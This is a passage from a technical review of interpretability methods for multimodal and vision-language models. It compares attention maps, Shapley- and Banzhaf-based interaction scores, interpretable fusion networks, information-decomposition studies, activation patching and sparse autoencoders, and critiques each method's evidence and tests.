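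The amount of interaction is also an imperfect guide to how hard a model is to explain. Bordt and von Luxburg found very strong interactions in nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a case by looking up the most similar past cases. Yet a person can understand such a decision by looking at those cases. The formal argument proves that a list of separate contributions can't fully describe an interactive model, but another form of explanation may still work.

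This problem mostly doesn't arise in multimodal models that behave additively, as Hessel and Lee's results suggest many do on natural tasks. However, someone has to measure a model's interactions to know whether it is additive, and a low average can still hide exceptions. In the blood-cell study, interactions barely mattered overall but accounted for much of the evidence for the rarest type.

Finally, adding text can make an explanation easier to read. A heat map for an image classifier shows where the model found evidence, but not what the model recognized there. With CLIP, a reader can select the words "hot dog" in a caption and see which region they matched, so the caption labels parts of the image. This helps only if the method correctly identifies what affected the score.

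## Tests of methods that explain interactions

The easiest way to explain a vision-language model is to look at its attention. Running the model already produces a weight from each word to each earlier patch of the image, so drawing these weights as a heat map takes almost no extra computation. Attention weights are different from interactions between words and patches, although the heat map looks like a list of such interactions.

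### Attention maps

An attention weight shows how much of a patch's information a layer mixes into a word, but not how that information affects the answer. Suppose a word's attention weights are 0.9 for a patch of sky and 0.1 for a patch of water, and that at full weight the sky would add 0 points to the final score and the water 20. The sky then contributes 0.9 × 0 = 0 points and the water 0.1 × 20 = 2, yet a heat map of the weights highlights the sky. Attention weights also can't be negative, so they can't show that a patch lowered the score.

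According to Moeller and colleagues, researchers proposed attention weights as explanations of transformers, but several later papers disputed this because the weights reflect only one aspect of a model's reasoning. In the brain-cancer study by Swift and colleagues, the correlation between attention and interaction was only 0.12. This single result comes from small fusion networks, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above.

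In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended attention maps to transformers that combine images and text. Their method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the weight changed. It drops negative products, averages the rest over the parallel attention units in each layer, and accumulates the results through the network. In the example, the gradient is 0 for the sky and 20 for the water, so the method correctly scores the sky 0 and the water 2.

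This method, often called GAME, still produces one map for the whole caption. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues tested it with a pointing game in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025). They joined four photographs into one image, wrote a caption naming one to four of the objects, and measured how much of the explanation linked each word to the right photograph. GAME scored 61% when the caption named one object, 43% with two, 33% with three and 28% with four.

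Most of that decline follows from the design of the test. If a caption names four objects and the same map is used for all four words, on average only a quarter of the map can lie in the right place for any one word, however accurate it is. The low score therefore confirms that a single map can't match words to regions, but it is weak evidence of whether GAME finds the regions that affect the model's output.

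### Separating the additive part from the interaction

DIME, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on Hessel and Lee's EMAP. In the earlier example, EMAP split the picnic post's score of 6 into an additive part of 3 and an interaction of 3. DIME explains each part separately by hiding words and image regions and fitting a simple model to how that part changes. The reader sees the text and image highlighted once for the additive part and again for the interaction.

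The second pair shows which words and regions take part in the interaction, but not which word goes with which region. The method is also slow, because each altered copy of the post needs new averages over many other texts and photographs. According to *MultiViz*, this approach may not scale beyond two modalities.

*MultiViz* is a set of tools that includes EMAP and DIME and divides an explanation into four stages:

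- the importance of each word or image region within its own modality
- interactions between the modalities
- the internal features that these inputs activate, with other examples that activate the same features most strongly
- the weights that combine those features into a prediction, taken from a linear model that uses as few features as possible

For the second stage, *MultiViz* adds a method based on the mixed derivative. The user picks a word, and the method computes the gradient of the score with respect to the list of numbers that represents that word. It sums the components of this gradient, then differentiates the sum with respect to every pixel. This avoids the averages that slow down DIME. In one published example, choosing the word "birds" highlights all the birds in the photograph.

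Adding the components can hide an interaction. If a pixel raises the effect of one component by 3 and lowers the effect of another by 3, the total is zero and the pixel stays dark. The birds example can't reveal this failure, because it only shows that the method found what a person would expect. The other experiments mostly measure whether people can use the explanations, for instance to predict a model's answers, rather than whether the highlighted pixels affected the score.

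### Scoring each pair of patch and word

Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, give every patch-word pair its own score. For a set S of other patches and words, they calculate

Δ(S) = v(S + patch + word) − v(S + patch) − v(S + word) + v(S)

where v is the model's score when it receives only the listed inputs. This is the four-score difference from the earlier sections, applied to one patch and one word. The pair's final score is a weighted average of Δ(S) over all possible sets S. With Shapley weights, every size of S counts equally, and so does every set of the same size.

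Wang and Wang call a pair synergistic if its score is positive and suppressive if it is negative. Four made-up cases show what the signs can mean:

| Relationship | Neither | Patch only | Word only | Both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Each strengthens the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | +3 |
| Both give the same evidence | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| The word cancels the patch | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

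The last two rows have the same score but need opposite explanations. In one, the patch and the word give the same evidence, so either would have been enough. In the other, the word cancels the patch. Wang and Wang acknowledge that a negative score can mean either redundancy or conflict, but in their examples they mostly describe it as conflict or filtering.

Wang and Wang estimate each pair's score from up to 128 random sets. On a laptop, this took about 70 seconds per question, or almost ten hours for 500 questions. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it can work on closed models that return a numerical score.

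However, the printed algorithm may not compute Shapley interactions. It draws every subset with equal probability, which gives a related measure called the Banzhaf index. With 49 patches and 11 words, nearly all subsets contain between 20 and 40 of the 60 inputs, so the result describes interactions in a photograph and caption that are about half hidden. Elsewhere the paper says the sampling accounts for subset size, which would bring the weights closer to Shapley's. For each pair of inputs, the algorithm also uses only the subsets that contain neither input, which are about a quarter of those drawn. An estimate from 128 subsets is therefore based on about 32 differences for each pair.

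Wang and Wang support the method with examples and dataset averages, not by removing the highest-scoring inputs and testing the effect. In one example, a model correctly diagnosed Cornelia de Lange syndrome, a rare genetic disease. The positive pairs lay around the eyebrows and the groove above the upper lip, where doctors look for signs of the disease. In another, a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", and the pairs involving the white dog were mostly negative. Wang and Wang interpret this as helpful suppression of misleading evidence.

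They also describe harmful suppression, helpful synergy and harmful synergy. With these four categories, a positive or negative interaction can be used to explain either a correct or a wrong answer. In the six question-answering examples, interactions were mostly positive for two of the three correct answers and one of the three wrong ones. A test would have to use the interactions to predict which answers are wrong before anyone checks them.

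The explanations of wrong answers also depend on which score the method explains. In one case the model answered "orange" for the colour of a white bottle top, and Wang and Wang attribute the error to positive interactions with colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge. This makes sense if v is the score for "orange". But they first define v as the score for the model's predicted answer and then describe that answer as the correct one. If v is the score for "white", the same positive interactions would have made the correct answer more likely.

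Wang and Wang calculate what share of the total interaction strength is positive. Their dataset averages are close to the 50% that random errors would produce if they were as often positive as negative. The averages were 51.5% and 51.7% for question answering, and 53.7% and 55.8% for matching captions to images. The shares for three genetic diseases were 61%, 59% and 54%, which matches the order of how distinctive the patients' faces are. This is suggestive, but three numbers would fall in a predicted order by chance one time in six.

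### Deletion and pointing tests on CLIP

Moeller and colleagues tested their method more thoroughly. It also scores patch-word pairs, but takes advantage of the fact that CLIP's image and text encoders work separately until the last step. The method moves from a black image to the real photograph in 50 steps, and averages how strongly each of the encoder's output numbers responds to each feature of the image. It does the same for the caption, starting from blank tokens. The contribution of image feature i and text feature j is then

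(aᵢ − rᵢ) × Σₖ JᵃₖᵢJᵇₖⱼ × (bⱼ − sⱼ)

where a and b are the real inputs, r and s are the blank ones, and Jᵃ and Jᵇ are the averaged responses of output number k. Adding up these contributions over all the numbers that represent a patch and a word gives the score for that pair. Because the encoders are separate, the method needs 50 steps on each side instead of 50 × 50 combinations.

In a deletion test, researchers remove the patches that an explanation ranks highest and measure how fast the model's score falls. In an insertion test, they start with an empty image and add those patches first. The usual summary is the area under the resulting curve, which should be small for deletion and large for insertion. For pointing, Moeller and colleagues selected an object's name in the caption and checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside the box that people had drawn around the object. The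 table gives their results for OpenAI's original CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moeller and colleagues | 16.3 | 24.4 | 79.0% |
| Interaction-CAM (simpler gradient method) | 21.0 | 20.5 | 54.6% |
| Direct products of patch and word representations | 20.9 | 20.6 | 38.1% |
| InteractionLIME (fits a simpler model) | 20.3 | 20.6 | 34.9% |
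| Random order | 20.5 | 20.5 | – |

Only one of the four methods clearly beats a random ordering of patches in the deletion and insertion tests. Interaction-CAM points to the right object more than half the time but ranks patches no better than chance, so a heat map can look sensible without showing what matters most to the score. When Moeller and colleagues removed words instead of patches, InteractionLIME did about as well as their own method.

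These deletion tests keep the whole caption and remove patches, so they depend only on each patch's total over all the words and don't check individual word-patch pairs. An ordinary heat map already provides these totals. Deleting patches also creates unnatural images.

Moeller and colleagues therefore added a test with ordinary inputs. They replaced one object in a caption with a plausible alternative that wasn't in the picture, and compared how much the original and replacement words contributed when paired with the object's region. In 100 hand-written examples, CLIP's overall score fell in 95.2% of cases, and so did the contribution of that pair. In a larger set of automatically generated captions, the overall score fell in 89.1% and the contribution in 74.1%. This test gives better evidence about pairs than deletion does, because it changes only one part of the caption.

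The method can also show that mismatches count against a caption, which a heat map of attention weights cannot. In photographs with two named objects, pairing a word with its own object contributed positively 97.1% of the time, while pairing it with the other object contributed negatively 65.6% of the time.

Pointing scores are harder to interpret because they depend on both the explanation and the model. When an explanation points to the wrong place, the test alone can't show which one caused the error. With the same explanation method, one openly available version of CLIP scored 63.3% on COCO before extra training on that collection and 83.2% afterwards. Moeller and colleagues conclude that the training improved how well the model matches words with objects. This is plausible, but they also use the same measure to show that their explanation method is better than its rivals.

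Moeller and colleagues warn that their results are not guaranteed to be faithful. For speed, they explain the model from its second-to-last layer, where each position already contains information from other parts of the image or caption. The evidence may therefore have come from a different part of the photograph than the highlighted patch.

### FIxLIP and the choice of test

Baniecki and colleagues' own method, FIxLIP, treats the explanation as a prediction problem. It hides random sets of patches and words, records CLIP's score for each, and finds the numbers e that best reproduce those scores:

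predicted score = e₀ + the sum of eᵢ over visible inputs + the sum of eᵢⱼ over visible pairs

Each pair can be two patches, two words, or a patch and a word. Each input stays visible with probability p. At p = 0.5, every subset is equally likely and the result is a form of the Banzhaf index. Raising p to 0.7 gives the model more complete images and captions, which are closer to its training data.

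Like Moeller and colleagues, Baniecki and colleagues save time by using CLIP's separate encoders. They can score all one million combinations of 1,000 partly hidden images and 1,000 partly hidden captions with only 2,000 encodings. In one comparison, this made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole explanation about five times faster. The method still needs a lot of computation. The main experiments used about two million scores for each explanation, while methods that give each input a single number take about a second. Because the number of input pairs grows quickly, the researchers usually kept only the 72 most important inputs for larger models, which form 2,556 pairs.

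In the pointing game with four joined photographs, the methods that score pairs did far better than those that don't:

| Method | One object named | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP (one map) | 68% | 45% | 33% | 28% |
| Shapley values | 70% | 56% | 46% | 37% |
| FIxLIP (p = 0.7) | 83% | 81% | 83% | 85% |
| Moeller and colleagues | 73% | 88% | 89% | 92% |

Moeller and colleagues' method performs best whenever the caption names two or more objects. But Baniecki and colleagues found that FIxLIP did better than Moeller and colleagues' method, Grad-ECLIP and GAME on insertion and deletion. Baniecki and colleagues' version of the test removes patches and words together. For each number of visible inputs, it uses the explanation to predict which set will score highest and which will score lowest, then measures the gap between CLIP's actual scores for the two.

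Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the results reverse because Moeller and colleagues' method covers only cross-modal pairs. It leaves out each input's separate effect and the interactions within the photograph and within the caption. This omission puts the method at a disadvantage in a test of the whole score, but not in a test of whether words match regions. FIxLIP also has an advantage on insertion and deletion because Baniecki and colleagues fit it to CLIP's scores on partly hidden inputs, then test it on more inputs hidden in the same way. They report that FIxLIP becomes less faithful as the number of inputs grows.

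One of their own examples shows why pointing and faithfulness can conflict. In one photograph, the strongest interaction linked the word "doll" in the caption to a patch of the image containing the printed word "dollar". If CLIP matched the two words by their spelling, a faithful explanation has to point at the printed word, and it would fail a pointing test. An explanation that pointed at the doll would pass the test but hide the model's mistake.

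Newer work has reduced the computation needed. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's score from which inputs are visible. It then calculates the trees' interactions exactly, which is much easier than calculating the original model's. On 200 COCO photographs with captions, ProxySHAP gave better insertion and deletion results than FIxLIP's regression with limits of 1,000 to 100,000 runs of CLIP.

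The trees don't match the model perfectly, so Thies and colleagues also tried estimating the interactions in the leftover error and adding them back. This correction helps in small problems, but its random error grows with the number of inputs, both in total and in each interaction. For CLIP, with 60 to 72 inputs, the correction took about ten times as long and didn't improve the explanation.

### InTense and false interactions

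Researchers can also design a network so that its weights show how much each interaction matters, instead of explaining a finished network. *Interpretable Tensor Fusion* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) describes one such network, InTense. Each modality has its own encoder, which produces a list of numbers. InTense keeps these lists and also multiplies every number in one list by every number in another. A final layer takes a weighted sum of the lists and products, and the size of the weights on each list or set of products gives a relevance score for that modality or interaction.

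A simple version of this design reports interactions that don't exist. Suppose each encoder learns to include the constant 1 among its outputs. Multiplying a text feature by the image encoder's 1 leaves it unchanged, so the products also contain the evidence that each source provides on its own. The network can then express a purely additive rule using only the weights meant for interactions.

Training even encourages the network to represent separate evidence as an interaction. It penalises large weights, and in the simplest version the penalty depends on the sum of the groups' sizes. If the text feature needs a weight of 3 and the image feature a weight of 4, keeping them in separate groups gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7. Putting both among the products gives one group of size √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the penalty is lower.

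Varshneya and colleagues keep a product from copying a single modality by subtracting each feature's average before multiplying, which turns a constant 1 into 0. This isn't enough with three modalities. If two features are always equal and randomly take the values +1 and −1, neither is constant, but their product is always 1. A three-way product that includes them can therefore still copy the third modality. The full method also subtracts the averages of such combinations.

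InTense was tested on artificial sequences of letters with a known rule. When three of ten modalities contained separate evidence, those three got the high scores. When the answer was an XOR of two modalities and a third was irrelevant, InTense gave a high score only to the interaction between the first two. An earlier method, MultiRoute, gave most of the credit to a three-way interaction that had no role in the answer.

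When modalities share information, redundant evidence can still appear as an interaction after the correction by Varshneya and colleagues. They write that a corrected higher-order product can't learn a combination of lower-order features, but their theorem proves only a weaker claim about averages. Suppose text and image contain the same feature, which is 2 in a third of cases and −1 in the rest, so its average is already zero. Multiplying the two copies gives 4 or 1, with an average of 2. Subtracting that average leaves 2 or −1, which is the original feature. Neither artificial task tested this case.

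InTense's accuracy suggests that its extra readability costs little. On six real datasets, Varshneya and colleagues report that their models came within two percentage points of MulT, an opaque multimodal transformer that is among the most accurate standard methods. They also tested MNL, a version of InTense without products, whose score is additive:

| Dataset | Task | MNL (additive) | InTense |
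|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD | sarcasm | 67.4% | 69.6% |
| UR-Funny | humour | 63.4% | 65.1% |
| MOSI | sentiment | 80.8% | 79.7% |
| MOSEI | sentiment | 80.5% | 81.5% |
| AV-MNIST | written and spoken digits | 72.4% | 72.8% |
| ENRICO | app screen designs | 47.1% | 50.8% |

Adding the products raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.7 points on five datasets and lowered it on the sixth. InTense gave interactions an important role in detecting sarcasm, but text alone scored highest on three of the four datasets for which the paper shows relevance scores. For most of these tasks, using the additive model instead would lower accuracy by only a point or two. Both models score whole modalities, so the scores don't show which word or expression mattered.

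### A separate expert for each type of information

*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) presents a model based on partial information decomposition. For two modalities, the model has four smaller networks, called experts, which are meant to capture the information unique to each modality, the redundant information and the synergy. Another network takes both inputs and computes a weight for each expert. The prediction is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs, and the weights are the explanation.

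All four experts receive both modalities, so only training can make them specialise. Xin and colleagues run each example again with one modality's representation replaced by random numbers. The output of the expert for unique text information should stay the same when they replace the image and change when they replace the text. The redundancy expert's output should stay the same in both cases, and the synergy expert's output should change in both.

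The last rule doesn't identify cross-modal interaction, because an additive expert that uses both modalities also satisfies it. A high weight on the "synergy" expert therefore shows only that the model used both modalities. The weights also depend on both inputs, so the photograph can change even the contribution of an expert for unique text information.

Xin and colleagues compared the model with an ordinary MulT that used the same encoders:

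| Dataset | Measure | MulT | I2MoE with MulT | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI (Alzheimer's disease) | accuracy | 59.6% | 65.1% | 1.07 → 6.70 |
| MIMIC (death within a year) | accuracy | 72.4% | 69.8% | 0.27 → 1.39 |
| IMDB (film genres) | F1 | 59.7 | 61.0 | 1.07 → 4.42 |
| MOSI (sentiment) | accuracy | 68.8% | 71.9% | 0.13 → 0.67 |
| ENRICO (app screen designs) | accuracy | 47.4% | 48.2% | 0.54 → 2.35 |

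Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets, but the model had four to six times as many parameters. On MIMIC it took about 15 times as long to train and six times as long to make predictions. Xin and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on MIMIC to one outcome being much more common than the other, and argue that the model became better at telling the outcomes apart. With MulT, however, the AUC barely changed, rounding to 0.688 in both cases. MulT was also a weak comparison on MOSI, where a simpler opaque method called low-rank fusion reached 76.6%.

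Extra parameters alone don't explain the improvement on ADNI. When Xin and colleagues kept all the experts but removed the training rules that make them specialise, accuracy fell to 58.7%, slightly below plain MulT. But the improvement depended on replacing missing modalities with random numbers. Accuracy was 59.9% with averages and 59.5% with zeros, no better than MulT. Nothing in the definitions of unique, redundant and synergistic information implies that random numbers should work better than averages.

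In one example, the model correctly labelled a film as an animation. The expert for unique image information and the redundancy expert both supported the label, while the synergy expert opposed it. This explanation is reasonable because the poster showed cartoon characters. But all five datasets are real, and nobody knows the true mix of information in them. InTense was at least tested on recovering a known XOR. Each of I2MoE's experts is also a transformer as opaque as the original, and Xin and colleagues suggest applying attribution methods inside the experts as future work.

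## Measurements inside vision-language models

Most of the methods described so far change a model's inputs and measure how its output responds. They can detect an interaction between a photograph and a question, but they can't show where in the network it happens. Researchers can investigate this in openly available models, where they can read and change the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

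### Decomposing a model's answers

*A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applies PID to 26 openly available models from 11 families, with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters. The two sources are the image and the text, which contains the question and the answer options. The target is the model's answer, right or wrong, so the result describes the model rather than the task.

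For each multiple-choice question, the researchers ran the model with both inputs, with only the image masked, and with only the text masked, and recorded the probability of each option. To mask an input, they replaced its embeddings (the lists of numbers that enter the language model) with random noise of the same average and spread, which removed the content but kept the numbers in their usual range. If the options' probabilities totaled less than 0.3, they treated the answer as an even guess, so that small probabilities wouldn't be mistaken for a confident answer. They then averaged each input's embeddings into a single list and passed the lists and probabilities to the neural-network estimator from Liang and colleagues' 2023 paper on PID.

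Redundant and image-unique information were small in nearly every case, so the main comparison is between synergy and text-unique information. Synergy was high on MMBench, which tests general visual reasoning, and on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in the picture. Text-unique information was more important on Reefknot, which tests understanding of how objects are related, and on PMC-VQA, which contains medical questions. Xiu and colleagues call MMBench and POPE synergy-driven, and Reefknot and PMC-VQA knowledge-driven.

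The Qwen-VL and InternVL model families had relatively high synergy, which Xiu and colleagues call a fusion-centric strategy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian were language-centric. On MMBench, synergy was 1.11 bits for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 bits for Gemma3-4B. The families kept roughly the same relative positions on both kinds of task.

Across the 26 models, those with more synergy tended to be more accurate and to lose more accuracy without the image. The table gives rank correlations:

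| Benchmark | Synergy and accuracy | Text-unique information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| POPE | 0.74 | −0.01 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Xiu and colleagues also report that when a larger version of a model is more accurate, it tends to have more synergy. Across the ten comparisons in their table, the correlation is only about 0.5, which could easily be due to chance.

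### How multiple choice turns image evidence into synergy

Suppose a benchmark asks whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and the order of the options varies:

| | Photograph of a cat | Photograph of a dog |
|---|---|---|
| A. cat, B. dog | A | B |
| A. dog, B. cat | B | A |

As with sarcasm, neither input alone gives any information about the answer. The photograph clearly shows the animal but doesn't indicate the correct letter, and neither do the options. PID therefore counts the whole answer as synergy, although the only interaction is looking up the letter for "cat".

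Something similar probably happened with the 26 models. When Xiu and colleagues masked the text, the models had no options to choose between. In one published example, all four models shown then gave each option a probability of 25%.

If the image alone provides no information about the answer, its redundant and unique parts are both zero. The PID equations then leave only the information the text provides alone and the information the image adds to it. The method counts the latter as synergy, so it can't separate an image's own evidence from an interaction with the question. This would also explain why it hardly mattered how the embeddings were averaged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's synergy on MMBench was 1.112 bits with all three averaging methods that Xiu and colleagues tried.

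The correlation with image removal is therefore weaker support than it seems. It confirms that the measure reflects how much a model relies on the image, but the estimator itself works by removing the image, and separate evidence could produce the same correlation.

Masking can also hide synergy. In one example, Gemma 3 had to identify Massachusetts on a map. It strongly favoured Vermont without the map and answered correctly with it, yet the method found no synergy. Xiu and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence overrode a language bias without combining with it.

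There may be a simpler reason. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, use nearly the same procedure and print the formula for the information that the text provides about one question:

Σ p(y | text) × log( p(y | text) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the model's average answer over all the questions. A confident "Vermont" can be as far from this average as a confident "Massachusetts". The measure then attributes all the information to the text and none to the image, even though the two predictions disagree. True mutual information avoids this because its text-only prediction must be the average of the model's answers over all the images that might accompany the text. A prediction made from noise need not equal that average. Part of the difference between model families could therefore come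 from how confidently each one answers when the image is missing.

Fang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 20 models and six benchmarks and found the same grouping of tasks and models. They used the same estimator with the same kind of averaging and masking, so their study doesn't independently test those choices. On POPE, the four parts add up to more than one bit for 16 of the 20 models, and to 1.38 bits for Gemma3-12B. These totals can't be literally correct, because the information about a yes-or-no answer can't exceed one bit. The models also scored between 73% and 84% on POPE without images. POPE balances its "yes" and "no" answers, so one would expect about 50% unless the answers can be predicted from the questions alone.

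PID scores may still capture something that simply removing the image misses. Fang and colleagues used them to decide which training examples to emphasise when fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This gave 64.3% accuracy on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, compared with 62.0% when all examples counted equally. Emphasising examples according to how much the image reduced the model's uncertainty gave 63.0%, 1.3 points less than PID (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.4). On Gemma3-12B, however, using PID lowered accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

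### Layers and training stages

Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens to see when synergy appears. This method passes a layer's internal state through the network's final output step to get a provisional answer. They applied PID to these provisional answers in six models. The early layers showed almost no information about the answer. In the middle and later layers, synergy appeared and text-unique information built up. At the last layer, synergy rose sharply and text-unique information fell, which they describe as a decisive fusion of the modalities.

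Only three of the six models showed the whole pattern. The logit lens gave no meaningful provisional answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and text-unique information kept rising to the end in InternVL3-2B.

The jump at the last layer may show when the answer becomes readable rather than when the model computes it. Training fits the output step to the last layer only, so an earlier layer may contain the answer in a form that this step can't decode. The 0.3 threshold could also sharpen the jump, because the procedure records an even guess until the score that a layer's provisional answer gives the options passes 0.3. Xiu and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.2 and 0.4 made little difference, but they tested this on final answers, where models usually choose one of the options.

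They also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and measured it at four points in each of its two stages. Synergy and text-unique information both stayed low during the first stage, which trains only the projector between the image encoder and the language model. Both rose sharply during the second stage, visual instruction tuning, which trains the projector and the language model together to follow instructions about images. Synergy became the largest part in the 7-billion-parameter version, and text-unique information became the largest in the 13-billion-parameter version.

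Xiu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to combine image and text mainly in the second stage. But text-unique information was also close to zero in the first stage, although the language model had already learned a great deal from text. This is probably because the model had not yet learned to answer these questions with a letter. If so, the second stage also taught it the answer format, and the measurement doesn't show how much of the rise in synergy came from that.

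### When visual evidence counts as language

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, seem to contradict the finding of a final burst of synergy. They studied two LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters on six kinds of question about photographs. At the last layer of LLaVA-1.5, text-unique information made up about 82% of the total and synergy about 6%. (The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but it is higher than that for every task in the tables.)

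Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies define their sources. Xiu and colleagues use the embeddings that enter the language model, before the image and text interact. Wu and colleagues use each layer's states, averaged separately over the image tokens and the question tokens. By the later layers, attention may have copied part of the image's content into the question tokens.

Suppose the question is "Is there pneumonia?" and the token for "pneumonia" takes in information about a shadow on the X-ray at layer 15. Measured from the inputs, the answer requires both the question and the X-ray, so it counts as synergy. Measured from the states at layer 20, the question tokens are enough, so the same answer counts as text-unique. The studies also differ in what they try to predict:

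| Study | Sources | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Xiu and colleagues | image and text embeddings at the input | the model's answer |
| Wu and colleagues | states of image and question tokens at each layer | the score of the correct answer |
| Fang and colleagues, main study | video and sound embeddings, with the question fixed | the model's answer |

Wu and colleagues tested whether visual evidence moves into the question tokens by blocking the flow from image tokens to question tokens in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6. They predicted that this would increase image-unique information, synergy and total information. All three increased for two of the six kinds of question. For questions about spatial relations, image-unique information rose from 0.72 to 0.85 bits, synergy rose from 0.85 to 1.07 bits, and total information rose by 8.6%.

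Blocking the flow also raised text-unique information for the spatial questions, from 21.5 to 23.1 bits. This result is harder to reconcile with their account, under which text-unique information should have fallen because the question tokens could no longer receive visual evidence directly. Wu and colleagues interpret the rise as inefficient compensation by the network, but it could also mean that their measure of text-unique information mostly reflects something other than visual evidence.

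These numbers are also implausibly large. An average total of 22 bits would be enough to pick out one question among four million, but the samples started at 900 questions per task. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values. They also selected questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't describe how the models make mistakes.

In their main study, Fang and colleagues measured how models combine video with sound when the question stays fixed. They tested three models on questions about music videos, such as whether a violin is playing the higher pitch. On questions meant to require both video and sound, synergy was 0.21 to 0.32 bits, while video-unique information was 1.25 to 1.42 bits. Removing the sound lowered accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points. These results are compatible with high synergy between image and question, because fixing the question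 excludes any interaction with it. A model can use the question to select relevant information from the video and still combine little of that information with the sound.

### Tracing visual information to the answer

PID describes a statistical relationship between inputs and answers. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't identify which parts of the network produce that relationship. To find those parts, researchers have to change the network's internal states and see how the answers change.

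In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) copied states from one run of a model into another run to trace visual information. They chose pairs of images that give different answers to the same question, such as a photograph and its mirror image for a question about left and right. They ran Qwen3-VL-4B on both images, then repeated the first run with some tokens' states replaced by those from the second. If the answer changes to the one for the second image, the replaced tokens contain the visual information that determines it.

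They score the change on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the second image's answer has a probability of 2% in the first run and 92% in the second. If the copied states raise it from 2% to 74%, the score is (74 − 2) / (92 − 2) = 0.8.

One test replaced the states of all the question tokens in every layer, so that the question tokens reflected one image and the image tokens reflected another. The table shows how often the answer matched the image reflected in the question tokens. In all other cases, it matched the image reflected in the image tokens.

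| Task | Drawings of simple shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Location of one object | 0% | 89.9% |

The model therefore gets an object's identity directly from the image tokens but computes spatial relations through the question tokens, which receive the visual information in the middle layers. Replacing the image tokens after that point does not affect the answer. This suggests that the model combines information from the image and the question well before the last layer, although Xiu and colleagues' layer measurements come from different models.

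The route also depends on the prompt. When the prompt listed the possible answers, object recognition shifted towards the question tokens. Xiu et al. and Fang et al. used only questions with listed options, so their results may not hold when the same models answer open questions.

Blocking a route can give a misleading picture of what a model normally does. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route from image tokens to answer, the model could switch to the question tokens and keep answering correctly. The experiment by Wu and colleagues has the same problem, since a blocked network may use routes that it otherwise wouldn't. Blocked information can also leak through other tokens. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes how tokens between the question and the answer copy the question's content, so the answer token can still get that content after losing its direct link to the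 question.

Blocking is more useful for finding which parts of an image matter. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) reports that, in LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking the flow to the text from the 10% of image tokens with the most attention cut performance by more than half on TextVQA, a set of questions about writing in photographs. Blocking the other 90% changed little. But attention is a poor guide to which individual tokens matter. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that many image tokens with high attention weights were unimportant when the researchers removed them one by one or in groups.

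These experiments show where visual information goes, but they don't measure the interaction, because the question stays the same. To measure it, researchers could swap the question as well as the image and calculate the four-score difference from earlier sections using the states at each layer. That would show where the question begins to change the image's effect.

### Neurons and sparse features

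Other researchers look for parts of a network that represent a recognisable concept. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described "multimodal neurons" in CLIP. One responded to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". This merging of words and objects also caused errors. For example, CLIP classified an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" as an iPod.

These neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, so the written word was part of a picture. A neuron that responds to either a spider or the word "spider" also represents redundancy more than interaction. Detecting the sarcasm in the picnic post would require something that responds differently to cheerful words when the photograph is grim.

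Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts. As *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, it converts a layer's state x into a longer list of features, most of them zero, then rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions. In the standard form, training minimises

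‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where x̂ is the rebuilt state and fᵢ the strength of feature i. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the state, and the second penalises using many features at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one concept, such as water or a cheerful tone.

Researchers can turn a feature up or down and see how the model's answer changes, which is better evidence of the feature's role than a label alone. *SAVERA* (2026) cites work by Pach and colleagues, who changed a multimodal model's output by altering sparse features in its image encoder. *Dr. No* (2026) adjusts features linked to answering and declining, so that a model refuses questions it can't answer from its input but still answers the others.

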